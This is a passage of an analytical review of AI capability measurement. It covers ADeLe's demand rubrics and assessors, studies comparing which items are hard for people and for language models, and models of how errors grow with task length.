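Burden and colleagues described an earlier method, the measurement layout, in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). An expert writes down how a system's abilities and an item's demands combine to produce success or failure, and Bayesian inference then finds the abilities that best explain the system's results. For example, if a robot in a maze reaches goals that stay in view but fails when they disappear behind a wall, poor memory is a more plausible explanation than poor sight. The estimated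 abilities then give a probability of success on a new maze. An expert has to build the model and annotate the items, which takes much more work than the method of Zhou and colleagues, who wanted one set of ratings that would work for any text question.

### The rubrics and the rater

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level.

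| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts and abstractions, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, telling what one knows from what one doesn't, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities |
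| Other sources of difficulty | atypicality, volume |

Atypicality measures how unusual an item is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. Volume measures how much work an item contains. Ten additions marked as a single question are harder than one addition, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, runs from 0, for a question that reveals its own answer, to 100, for an open-ended question whose answer nobody could guess.

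The levels are meant to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can solve an item at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Formally, an item is at level 4 if at least 95% of random groups of 10,000 people would include someone who solves it, but fewer than 95% of random groups of 1,000 would. The paper defines the level as the highest number that passes this test, but "highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", since a larger group is more likely to include a solver. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

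OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers had sampled about 22,000 items but dropped more than a quarter. They first removed items that GPT-4o judged inaccurate, subjective or ambiguous, then items where two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Both filters probably made results easier to predict, because success on a badly worded item depends partly on luck.

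To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences. GPT-4o's ratings also stayed consistent, at 0.92, when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions.

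This is good agreement, but the index is inflated on scales where nearly every item gets the same rating, and people who had not worked on the paper might agree less. Some disagreements were large. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human consensus rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4, probably because the people counted fertilisation as natural science.

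### From ratings to abilities

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on a scale by plotting its success rate at each demand level and fitting a falling S-shaped curve. But almost every item demands several abilities. If a system fails an item that requires a little critical thinking and a lot of medical knowledge, the failure is poor evidence about its critical thinking.

To solve this, they count an item on a scale only if none of its other demands is higher, a method they call the dominant slice. For example, one question about a population demands level 2 of identifying relevant information and no more than level 1 of anything else, so it counts at level 2 on the curve for that ability. A question about a 58-year-old man also demands level 2 of that ability but level 5 of applied-science knowledge, so it counts only on the applied-science curve.

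For natural-science knowledge, this rule leaves 3,785 items. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of them, and its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is its ability on that scale. The model solves more than half of the items at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5, so it still fails some items below its ability level. In practice, the researchers calculate ability as the area under the curve, which gives nearly the same number when the curve starts close to 100%.

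The 62% depends on the mix of items. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower the model's average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues describe these abilities as completely independent of other tasks and other AI systems. Independence from other systems is an advantage over item response theory, because adding new models to a study doesn't change the old models' abilities. Methods that extract abilities from many models' scores are less stable. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three underlying abilities in language models, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found only one. The project's *ADELE technical blog* therefore argues for choosing a moderate number of abilities in advance.

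The measured abilities still depend on which items the battery contains, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement. An item that demands level 4 natural science can also demand level 4 mathematics and still count toward the science curve. A battery with many such items would lower the measured science ability of a model that is weak at mathematics.

### One item worked through

Consider a logic question with four premises: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.) Zhou and colleagues suggest that a question like this may demand level 4 of logical reasoning and level 0 of understanding other minds. One of the models they tested, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3. Their simplest predictor puts the difference into the same formula as the Rasch model:

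1 / (1 + exp(−(4.3 − 4))) = 0.57

The model would therefore have a 57% chance of success if logical reasoning were all that mattered. When an item makes several demands, this predictor calculates a probability for each and takes a kind of average. It needs no training beyond measuring the abilities. Its best version reached an AUROC of 0.76 across the battery, with a calibration error of 0.11.

Averaging the probabilities can greatly overestimate a model's success on hard items. The same model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. A typical item in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities. The three probabilities are 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99, and the model solves 90.5% of the benchmark. Items in the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH Hard demand about level 4 of each ability, and sometimes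 level 5. The three probabilities average 0.58 at level 4 and still 0.34 at level 5, but the model solves only 13.3% of the items.

Multiplying the probabilities, as in a non-compensatory model, gives 0.20 at level 4 and 0.04 at level 5. The true figure lies between these two. One model's score on one benchmark isn't enough to show which rule is better, but it suggests that averaging overestimates a system's chance of success when an item is demanding in several ways at once.

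### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can also explain why a model does well on one reasoning benchmark and badly on another. They can even distinguish benchmarks on which a model scores similarly. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B solves 61.8% of OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% of GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that developers often cite as a test of reasoning. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A developer who saw only the two scores could easily think both benchmarks measure the same ability.

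Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items' ratings average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average is below 2 on every scale its creators did not mean to test. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it was sensitive only to attention and scanning. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the benchmark's questions do seem to depend heavily on finding the right details in a long patient record.

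Across the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. In both the Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, the largest model did only slightly better than the second-largest.

### Training an assessor

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on an item, without running the system. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of the 15 models to predict that model's past successes and failures from each item's 18 demand levels and unguessability. Each assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items with a series of simple tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3.

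They compared it with two assessors that predict from the question's text without giving readable reasons. One was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained to predict success from the full question. The other was a random forest that used the average of the question's GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers.

On held-out items from tasks that were also in the training data, the demand-based assessor had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. The Llama assessor ranked items about equally well, but its calibration error was 0.04, and the embedding assessor's was 0.03. The differences were larger on tasks that were not in the training data. The demand-based assessor fell only to 0.81, with a calibration error of 0.02, while the Llama assessor fell to 0.79 and the embedding assessor to 0.74. On entirely new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor reached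 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two fell considerably further.

The 0.84 on familiar tasks is less impressive than it looks because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 98.9% of the items in Date Arithmetic but only 27.2% of those in ChemLLMBench. Based on the published scores and item counts, a predictor that ignored the question and gave GPT-4o's average score on its benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.88 for the demand-based assessor. It would also be perfectly calibrated on average. This predictor wouldn't work on a new benchmark, which has no past scores, so the 0.75 is much better evidence that the ratings capture something general.

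### Which ratings matter

The supplement reports how well the assessor performs when the researchers remove ratings, use a simpler formula or replace the rubrics. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Inputs to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most important ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
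| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All 19, with logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| A single rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's levels of learning | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Miller and Tang's types of work | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Six of the ratings do almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks. The six are unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, forming abstractions, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and telling what one knows from what one doesn't. The comparison slightly favours the six, because the researchers chose them using results from all the benchmarks, including those they later held out.

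The best ratings also differ between families of models. Logical reasoning ranked second for Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but was not in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. Knowledge of natural sciences was in the top ten only for the DeepSeek models. This is a good reason to keep the full set of ratings, since a short list chosen for one family might miss what makes another fail.

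Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict success surprisingly well on familiar tasks, even though none of them describes an ability. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure much that their creators didn't intend. The three ratings probably also predict success because they help identify which benchmark an item comes from. They are much less useful on new benchmarks, where that information doesn't help.

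Logistic regression adds up weighted ratings, as the linear logistic test model does. It predicts less accurately than the random forest, which can also learn interactions, such as a demand that matters only when another is high. On new benchmarks it separated GPT-4o's successes from its failures well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study.

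In the most informative comparison, the researchers gave the assessor only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. The assessor did 0.11 worse with this single rating than with the 19 ratings on familiar tasks, but only 0.05 worse on new benchmarks. The full set also reduced calibration error on new benchmarks from 0.09 to 0.04. The 19 ratings are worth using because GPT-4o can produce them automatically, but much of what the assessor can predict about new benchmarks comes from general difficulty.

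The two taxonomies at the bottom of the table did worse than the single rating. Bloom's levels classify educational goals, from recalling facts to evaluating arguments, and Miller and Tang's categories cover types of work such as summarising and technical assistance. Combining Bloom's levels with the difficulty rating raised the AUROC to 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks.

No set of ratings could predict every failure. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, and it may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. It may also respond differently to two wordings that would get identical ratings.

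### Can a language model be trusted to rate the items?

GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test, and its results were the most predictable of the 15 models tested. This may be because it gave high ratings to the items it tends to get wrong. To check this, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rate the items instead. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.88, and the average AUROC for all 15 models hardly changed on familiar or new material. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed less well with the human consensus (0.74), but its ratings still gave an AUROC of 0.71 on new benchmarks.

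These results make it unlikely that the predictions depend on weaknesses peculiar to GPT-4o, although different language models may share some weaknesses. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from the human consensus. The correlations averaged −0.06 but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across scales. Each scale had only about 50 items, so the check could easily have missed a problem on particular scales.

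The most important rating is how much an item requires a solver to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, which is an odd thing to rate from a question's text. A language model might in effect be rating the question's overall difficulty. The rating would then help the assessor without explaining much. Agreement with people's ratings doesn't rule this out, since people may do the same.

### Whether the demands cause the failures

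In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that comparing demands with abilities gives a causal explanation of success and failure. In the *Nature* version, they reason that if DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B's quantitative ability dropped from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but if it dropped to 1, the score would fall greatly. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the model's ability or the items' demands.

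The ratings are also correlated. Across the battery, the demand for forming abstractions correlates at more than 0.8 with two other demands, including logical reasoning. If a model fails an item that demands a lot of both, we can't tell from the ratings which demand caused the failure. The linear logistic test model has the same problem when features always occur together.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations come from the benchmarks they happened to choose. They consider two abilities distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a lot of one and little of the other, and they hope to add more items that demand only a few abilities. This is a reasonable defence of the scales, but it doesn't show what caused any particular failure. Pairs of items that differ in only one demand would be much better evidence of that, and an item generator is well suited to producing them.

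### Newer models and harder items

The strongest model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024, and current models are far more capable. The item ratings are less likely to become outdated, because they don't come from any model's test results. Other researchers can reuse them. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the rated battery in its study of AI systems' propensities (what they tend to do, as opposed to what they can do). A developer with a new model can run it on the battery, then train an assessor on the results in seconds. A light version with 6,179 items omits many items whose ratings are nearly the same as others'.

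But an assessor needs failures to learn from. The most accurate model, o1, solved 84% of the battery, which left about 2,500 failures. A model that solved 98% would leave only about 320. The researchers checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct. At that error rate, a large share of the 320 apparent failures could be grading mistakes, and the assessor would partly be learning to predict the graders' mistakes.

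The battery has especially few very hard items outside the knowledge scales. The dominant slices contain 1,390 items at level 5 of applied-science knowledge, but only 13 for understanding other minds and one for verbal expression. Models such as o1 still succeed fairly often at level 5, so their measured ability depends on the shape of the curve above that level. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight when fitting the curve. Reported abilities above 5 are therefore extrapolations, and small differences between them mean very little.

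The researchers acknowledge the shortage and propose adding higher levels without changing the existing ones. The new items should have little effect on older models' measured abilities, since those models would presumably fail most of them. The shortage also leaves the assessors with few examples of what the best models cannot do. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason predictions are less accurate on new benchmarks.

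### Connecting the levels to people

By the rule of thumb for the levels, only about one person in 1,000 could solve the logic question about A and E, which is hard to believe. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most children can answer correctly by about age five.

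The researchers chose the tenfold steps as a starting assumption, based loosely on how many people reach each level of education, and left proper calibration to later work. The steps may well be smaller on some scales. If only a third as many people could solve items at each successive level, about one person in 27 could solve a level-4 item. A model with an ability of 4 in both logic and social understanding might then be exceptional by human standards in one and ordinary in the other.

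This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to use the scales to say that a model has reached human level, but much less for the assessor. The assessor is a random forest, which uses only the order of the levels, so its predictions would stay the same if every level 4 were relabelled 3.5.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aims to connect the scales to human populations. It keeps ADeLe's 18 scales and its method of setting levels by written criteria, which item response theory does not use.

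Checking the upper levels directly would be expensive. If one person in 10,000 can solve a level-5 item, a random sample of 10,000 people would contain one solver on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Researchers would have to test specialists instead and estimate how common those specialists are in the population.

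## Whether items that are hard for people are hard for models

Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task usually has no demand ratings, only a sense of how hard the task would be for a person. That sense helps only if models tend to fail where people do. Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's errors fall on the items that people find hard.

A model can have high concordance with human difficulty and still be unsafe to use on easy items. Suppose a model fails 10% of the items that people find easy and 90% of the items they find hard. Its errors follow human difficulty closely, but a person who used it only for easy items would still get a wrong answer one time in ten. A model that failed 1% of all items at random would have no concordance and would be much safer to use.

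### The 2024 study of easy items

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, some of whom later worked on ADeLe, had already studied both properties in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM series. The most capable was GPT-4. Each model attempted five kinds of task, with 15 wordings of the instructions for each.

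The researchers asked people, mostly non-experts, how likely an average person would be to fail each of a set of items. For most tasks, they then chose the item feature that best matched these expectations and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Basis of the difficulty score | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | number of letters | ngiotuq (quoting) | 50% |
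| Geography | how little known the city is | largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Science | people's assessments of difficulty | what light does when it shines through a diamond | 37% |
| Transforming text | amount of text and editing | extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

These scores show how hard people expect an item to be, which may differ from how many people get it wrong.

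Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, except when the BLOOM models did addition. But the models also failed on easy items. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right, after allowing for guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items. Zhou and colleagues concluded that none of the three series had a range of easy items on which users could rely on its answers. GPT-4 came close only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

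The easiest geography questions are easy only relative to the others, so a model's failures on them are not very surprising. People expected to fail a question about Toronto 92% of the time. Failures on short anagrams are more worrying, since people expected to fail "efe" (fee) only 18% of the time.

Newer models also gave users fewer signs that an answer might be wrong. Early models often produced output that was plainly not an answer. Models trained with human feedback nearly always answered, and many of the extra answers were plausible but wrong. These models seldom became much more likely to decline as items got harder.

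People might compensate by checking the answers. In a second experiment, participants judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. The researchers plotted how often this happened against difficulty for each task. Model errors and checking errors were both low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both tasks are simple to verify. People often accepted wrong answers on items they could tell were hard. A chemist would presumably catch more mistakes in chemistry than these participants did, but many people use models for subjects they don't know well.

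None of the 32 models reasoned at length before answering, and current models are far stronger. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples from four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

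### National error rates from Korea

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures human difficulty by the share of real candidates who got each item wrong. Its 664 mathematics problems come from South Korea's university entrance exam and cover 2014 to 2025. About half a million people take the exam each year, and a public educational broadcaster gathers answers from a large share of them. The broadcaster publishes error rates only for questions worth three or four points, so only 339 of the problems have error rates, and many of the easiest are excluded. Of the 339, 148 had error rates of 50% or less, and 78 had error rates above 75%.

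The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers compared quick answers with answers after extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of the items when it had to answer at once and 93.2% when it could reason at length.

Human error rates explained 27% of the variance in items' average accuracy for models without extended reasoning (a correlation of −0.52) and 18% for models with it (about −0.42). The points examiners assigned to each item explained only 15% and 5%, respectively. That comparison is a little unfair to the examiners, because the points could not distinguish a moderately hard item from one that almost everybody fails. Every item was worth either three or four points, and 263 of the 339 were worth four.

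Park and colleagues also predicted accuracy from five features of each question: the human error rate on a national exam, the points it was worth, the exam track or subject, its length, and whether it had a figure. Together these explained 44% of the variance in accuracy without extended reasoning and 42% with it. Leaving out the human error rate reduced the explained variance the most, by 8 percentage points without extended reasoning and 11 with it. With extended reasoning, leaving out question length reduced it nearly as much, by 9 points.

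The true concordance may be somewhat higher than these figures, because people and models were not always tested in the same format. Candidates chose from five options on 203 of the items, whereas the models had to produce the answers themselves. If 90% of candidates cannot solve an item and guess at random, the overall error rate will be 72% in the multiple-choice format and 90% without options. Only 9 of the 203 multiple-choice items were in the hardest group, compared with 69 of the 136 others. The examiners probably used the open format for their hardest problems, but guessing must account for some of the gap.

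Averaging over many models removes much of the randomness in any one model's answers, so human difficulty is likely to predict a single model's failures less well than it predicts the average across models.

### How models with equal scores differ

Two models can solve the same number of items and fail different ones. Park and colleagues compare them with a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG), which describes where extended reasoning helps. They first find the share of hard items on which a model has a higher error rate than people, and the same share for easy items. They then calculate how much each share falls when the model can reason at length:

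DRG = fall in the share for hard items − fall in the share for easy items

Suppose two models do worse than people on every item when they answer immediately. With extended reasoning, the first model still does worse on 20% of the hard items and 40% of the easy ones. Those shares fell by 80 and 60 percentage points, so its DRG is +20. The second model still does worse on 40% of the hard items and 20% of the easy ones, so its DRG is −20.

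A positive DRG therefore doesn't show that a model fails where people fail, since in this example the model with the positive DRG has its remaining weaknesses mostly on easy items. Park and colleagues' opening illustration gets this backwards, giving +18 to a model that fails the hard items and −4 to one that fails the easy ones. Their data, however, are consistent with the formula. Across 17 model families, a higher DRG tended to go with errors that became less closely tied to human difficulty when the models reasoned at length (a correlation of −0.81).

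| Model | Best score | DRG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.2% | +18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | +15.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.1% | −2.6 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.1 catch up with people mainly on hard items, while GPT-5 gained about evenly on hard and easy ones. Park and colleagues exaggerate when they call such contrasts "near-opposite", because a DRG of −4 is close to zero and only two of the 22 families they compared had a DRG of −5 or lower. They also describe Claude Sonnet 4 (−4.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+24.3) as comparably accurate, but the two models' best scores were 31.9% and 49.3%.

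Extended reasoning occasionally made a model fail an easy item. On one item that 38% of candidates got wrong, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, when told to answer directly. When it reasoned longer, it answered 16 or 4√13 in all five attempts. Among the 204 items that fewer than 60% of candidates failed, the researchers found only two to four such reversals in each of four models, counting only cases where the underlying model stayed the same.

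Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4% of the items, or all but two. For that model on this exam, the 2024 finding about easy items no longer matters much, because errors are rare at every level of difficulty. Memorization could have helped, since the exam papers are public. But GPT-5 did no worse on the 2025 exam, which took place after its training data ended, and Gemini 3 Pro's results showed a similar pattern over the years.

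### Reading, history and competition problems

Human and model difficulty agreed less consistently in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025). The researchers gave 18 open-weight models 549 questions from NAEP, the American school assessment, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. The models had to reply with a single letter. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to the correct option with the share of people who chose it. This method can show that one question is harder for a model than another even if the model answers both correctly.

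Difficulty for people and difficulty for models correlated most strongly on Cambridge questions for lower-intermediate learners (0.32 to 0.56). The correlations were weaker elsewhere and varied a lot between school grades. On some fourth-grade history questions, models were significantly more confident when the average pupil found the question harder. Difficulty for larger models did not match difficulty for people any more closely than it did for smaller models.

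These figures are a best case, because Säuberli and colleagues had adjusted each model's confidence to match people's answers to the same questions. The models' probabilities resembled one another much more than they resembled people's results, and the models were bad at predicting which wrong options would tempt people. The researchers suggest that models and people may be more alike in how they understand a text than in how they recall facts. Another possible reason is that history and economics questions more often included pictures, which the models received only as written descriptions.

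In competition mathematics, *RIDE* reports a correlation of −0.52 between a problem's difficulty level and the accuracy of 35 models. This matches the Korean figure for quick answers but is much weaker evidence. The researchers first averaged accuracy over all the problems at each level, which removes most of the variation between individual problems. The correlation also appears to rest on only ten levels, so it could be due to chance. Across the 2,000 individual problems, rated difficulty correlated with the models' error rate at 0.34, which explains about 11% of the variance. The levels follow a standard for rating competition problems and do not measure how many people failed them.

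Correlations between indirect measures of human difficulty and difficulty for models vary widely across benchmarks. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder problems. Answer length correlated at 0.56 on MATH but at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. This variation is a good reason not to substitute steps or length for human error rates.

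### Items that favour people or chatbots

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same overall ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. Test developers normally use DIF to look for items that are unfair to one sex or to speakers of another language. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied the method to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

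One study used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, one older and one newer model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. For each item, the researchers matched students and chatbots by their scores on the rest of the test, then used logistic regression to check whether one group still did better on that item. They flagged ten items on each test.

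Students solved 71% of the chemistry items on average and the chatbots solved 76%, but the two groups' published success rates on the 22 items had a correlation of only about −0.07. Knowing which items were hard for students would therefore not have helped predict which were hard for the chatbots.

On an item about conservation of mass, 98% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 48% of the students'. Two chemistry experts noted that solving it required considering the whole system, not just the original piece of metal. Chatbots also did better than students on an item that tempts students to think of table salt as made of atoms instead of ions.

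Students did better on items with partial diagrams of particles. They also did better on a gas problem, by 78% to 37%. Solvers had to infer from the phrase "were measured under the same conditions" that the volumes were proportional to the amounts of gas.

The experts gave plausible explanations, but they knew which group each item favoured before they explained it, and they did not examine the items that showed no difference. Pooling the chatbots can also hide whether an item is hard for all of them or only for the older ones. On several items that favoured students, the chatbots were right about half the time, which would also be the result if the three newer chatbots had solved those items and the three older ones had failed them.

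A chatbot's quirk can also recur in all twenty of its attempts, so those attempts are not equivalent to attempts by twenty students. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots' answers with those of randomly chosen people. Their method flagged nothing in 50 such trials on the entrance exam and was unreliable for only a few chemistry items. But randomly chosen people answer independently, so this check could not show whether repeated attempts had exaggerated the differences.

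### Whether the answers share a structure

The same items could be hard for models and people even if the two use different abilities to solve them. Psychometricians look for evidence of distinct abilities in the pattern of answers. If people who get one geometry item right also tend to get the others right, but not the algebra items, the test probably measures two abilities. Researchers can check whether the items form the same groups when many models take the test.

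Recent work of this kind has mostly used questionnaires, which have no right answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), for example, compares people's answers to four workplace questionnaires with those of language models acting as respondents. The models reproduced the groups of questions on work performance well. But on all four questionnaires, a single general factor accounted for too much of what the questions had in common, by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models' answers barely separated some attitudes that people distinguish.

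If the same happened on an ability test, the models' results would suggest one broad ability where people's results suggest several. But attitudes are very different from abilities, so these findings are weak evidence about whether models and people solve problems in the same way.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) estimates item parameters from people's answers, holds them fixed, and then places the models on that scale, which avoids assuming a shared structure. Large gaps between a model's predicted and actual answers show where the human scale does not fit that model. This paper also concerns a survey, but its method would work for test items, where such gaps would identify the items whose difficulty for people is a poor guide to the model's errors.

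### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define human difficulty. The 2024 study used people's expectations, the Korean study used national error rates, and *RIDE* used difficulty levels for competition problems. These measures can differ from one another, so some may match models' errors better than others. Error rates are the best measure for testing whether people and models find the same items hard, provided that both answer in the same format.

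The range of difficulty matters too. The 2024 study included additions of numbers with one to 100 digits, and almost any solver will make more mistakes at the top of that range. Säuberli and colleagues calculated each correlation within one subject and one grade or language level, where difficulty varies much less. The Korean data fall in between, since they cover a wide range but lack most of the easiest items.

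Items are also hard for different reasons in different subjects. A long addition gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake. A question about an obscure fact is hard for people who never learned it, but the fact may have appeared many times in a model's training data. A simple diagram can be easy for people and hard for a model. An average over a whole exam can hide these differences, and the chemistry test had enough items of the last two kinds to remove the correlation between human and model difficulty.

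When a model makes very few errors, their correlation with human difficulty can be low even if they all fall on the items people find hardest. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro's two errors on the Korean exam had been on the two hardest items, and that these were two standard deviations harder than average. The correlation would still be only about 0.15.

Extended reasoning can make a model's errors follow human errors more or less closely. Park and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's error rate on an item to the human error rate. A slope of 1 means the model's error rate rises as fast as the human rate. For the small Qwen3-VL-2B, extended reasoning raised the slope from 0.44 to 0.88. A weak model that fails nearly every item has a flat line, which steepens when reasoning lets the model solve some of the easier items. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.1's slope from 0.74 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro's slope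 with reasoning was 0.01, because with reasoning these models solved most of the hard items as well.

How much strong models reason may reveal more about them than their few errors do. In the Korean study, models wrote about 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point of candidates who failed an item. The correlation between token count and human failure rate was 0.59, stronger than the correlation of about −0.42 between human failure rate and model accuracy in the same condition. Human difficulty may therefore still help predict how much a model will reason about an item, even when it poorly predicts whether the model will fail.

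## Which generated features make models fail

Researchers can test whether a feature causes a model's failures by having a generator change that feature while trying to keep the rest of the item the same. But another feature may change with it, as when a larger graph takes more text to describe. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity responds to small disturbances. The response weakened as graph problems got harder, but largely because the problems also got longer.

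### Length and the errors of single steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent. It completes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time (0.999^100) and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, even though the steps in the longer task are no harder. Checking its work or splitting the task up should reduce failures caused by these occasional slips, but neither would help much if the model had no method for doing the task.

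Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore matter a lot on long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 0.999 to 0.9999 would hardly show on a test of single steps, but if steps were independent, it would raise success on 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument, but also reports that steps are not independent in practice. Models' accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

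Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding binary numbers, with about 200,000 prompts. The formula for independent steps fitted the results badly. They propose instead that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of a text, and that the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the task's length c, a noise rate r, and a number q that reflects how many plausible ways there are to go wrong. For q = 2, their formula reduces to:

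accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares the two formulas, with r chosen so that they agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent steps | Threshold formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 82% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2% |

If the threshold formula is right, a developer who tests a model only on tasks of up to 50 steps will see almost no errors and get no warning of what happens at 200.

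The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy matched the formula. They also made long multiplication easier with a prompt to write each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Much of the difficulty must have come from keeping track of the digits.

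### Simple but tedious tasks

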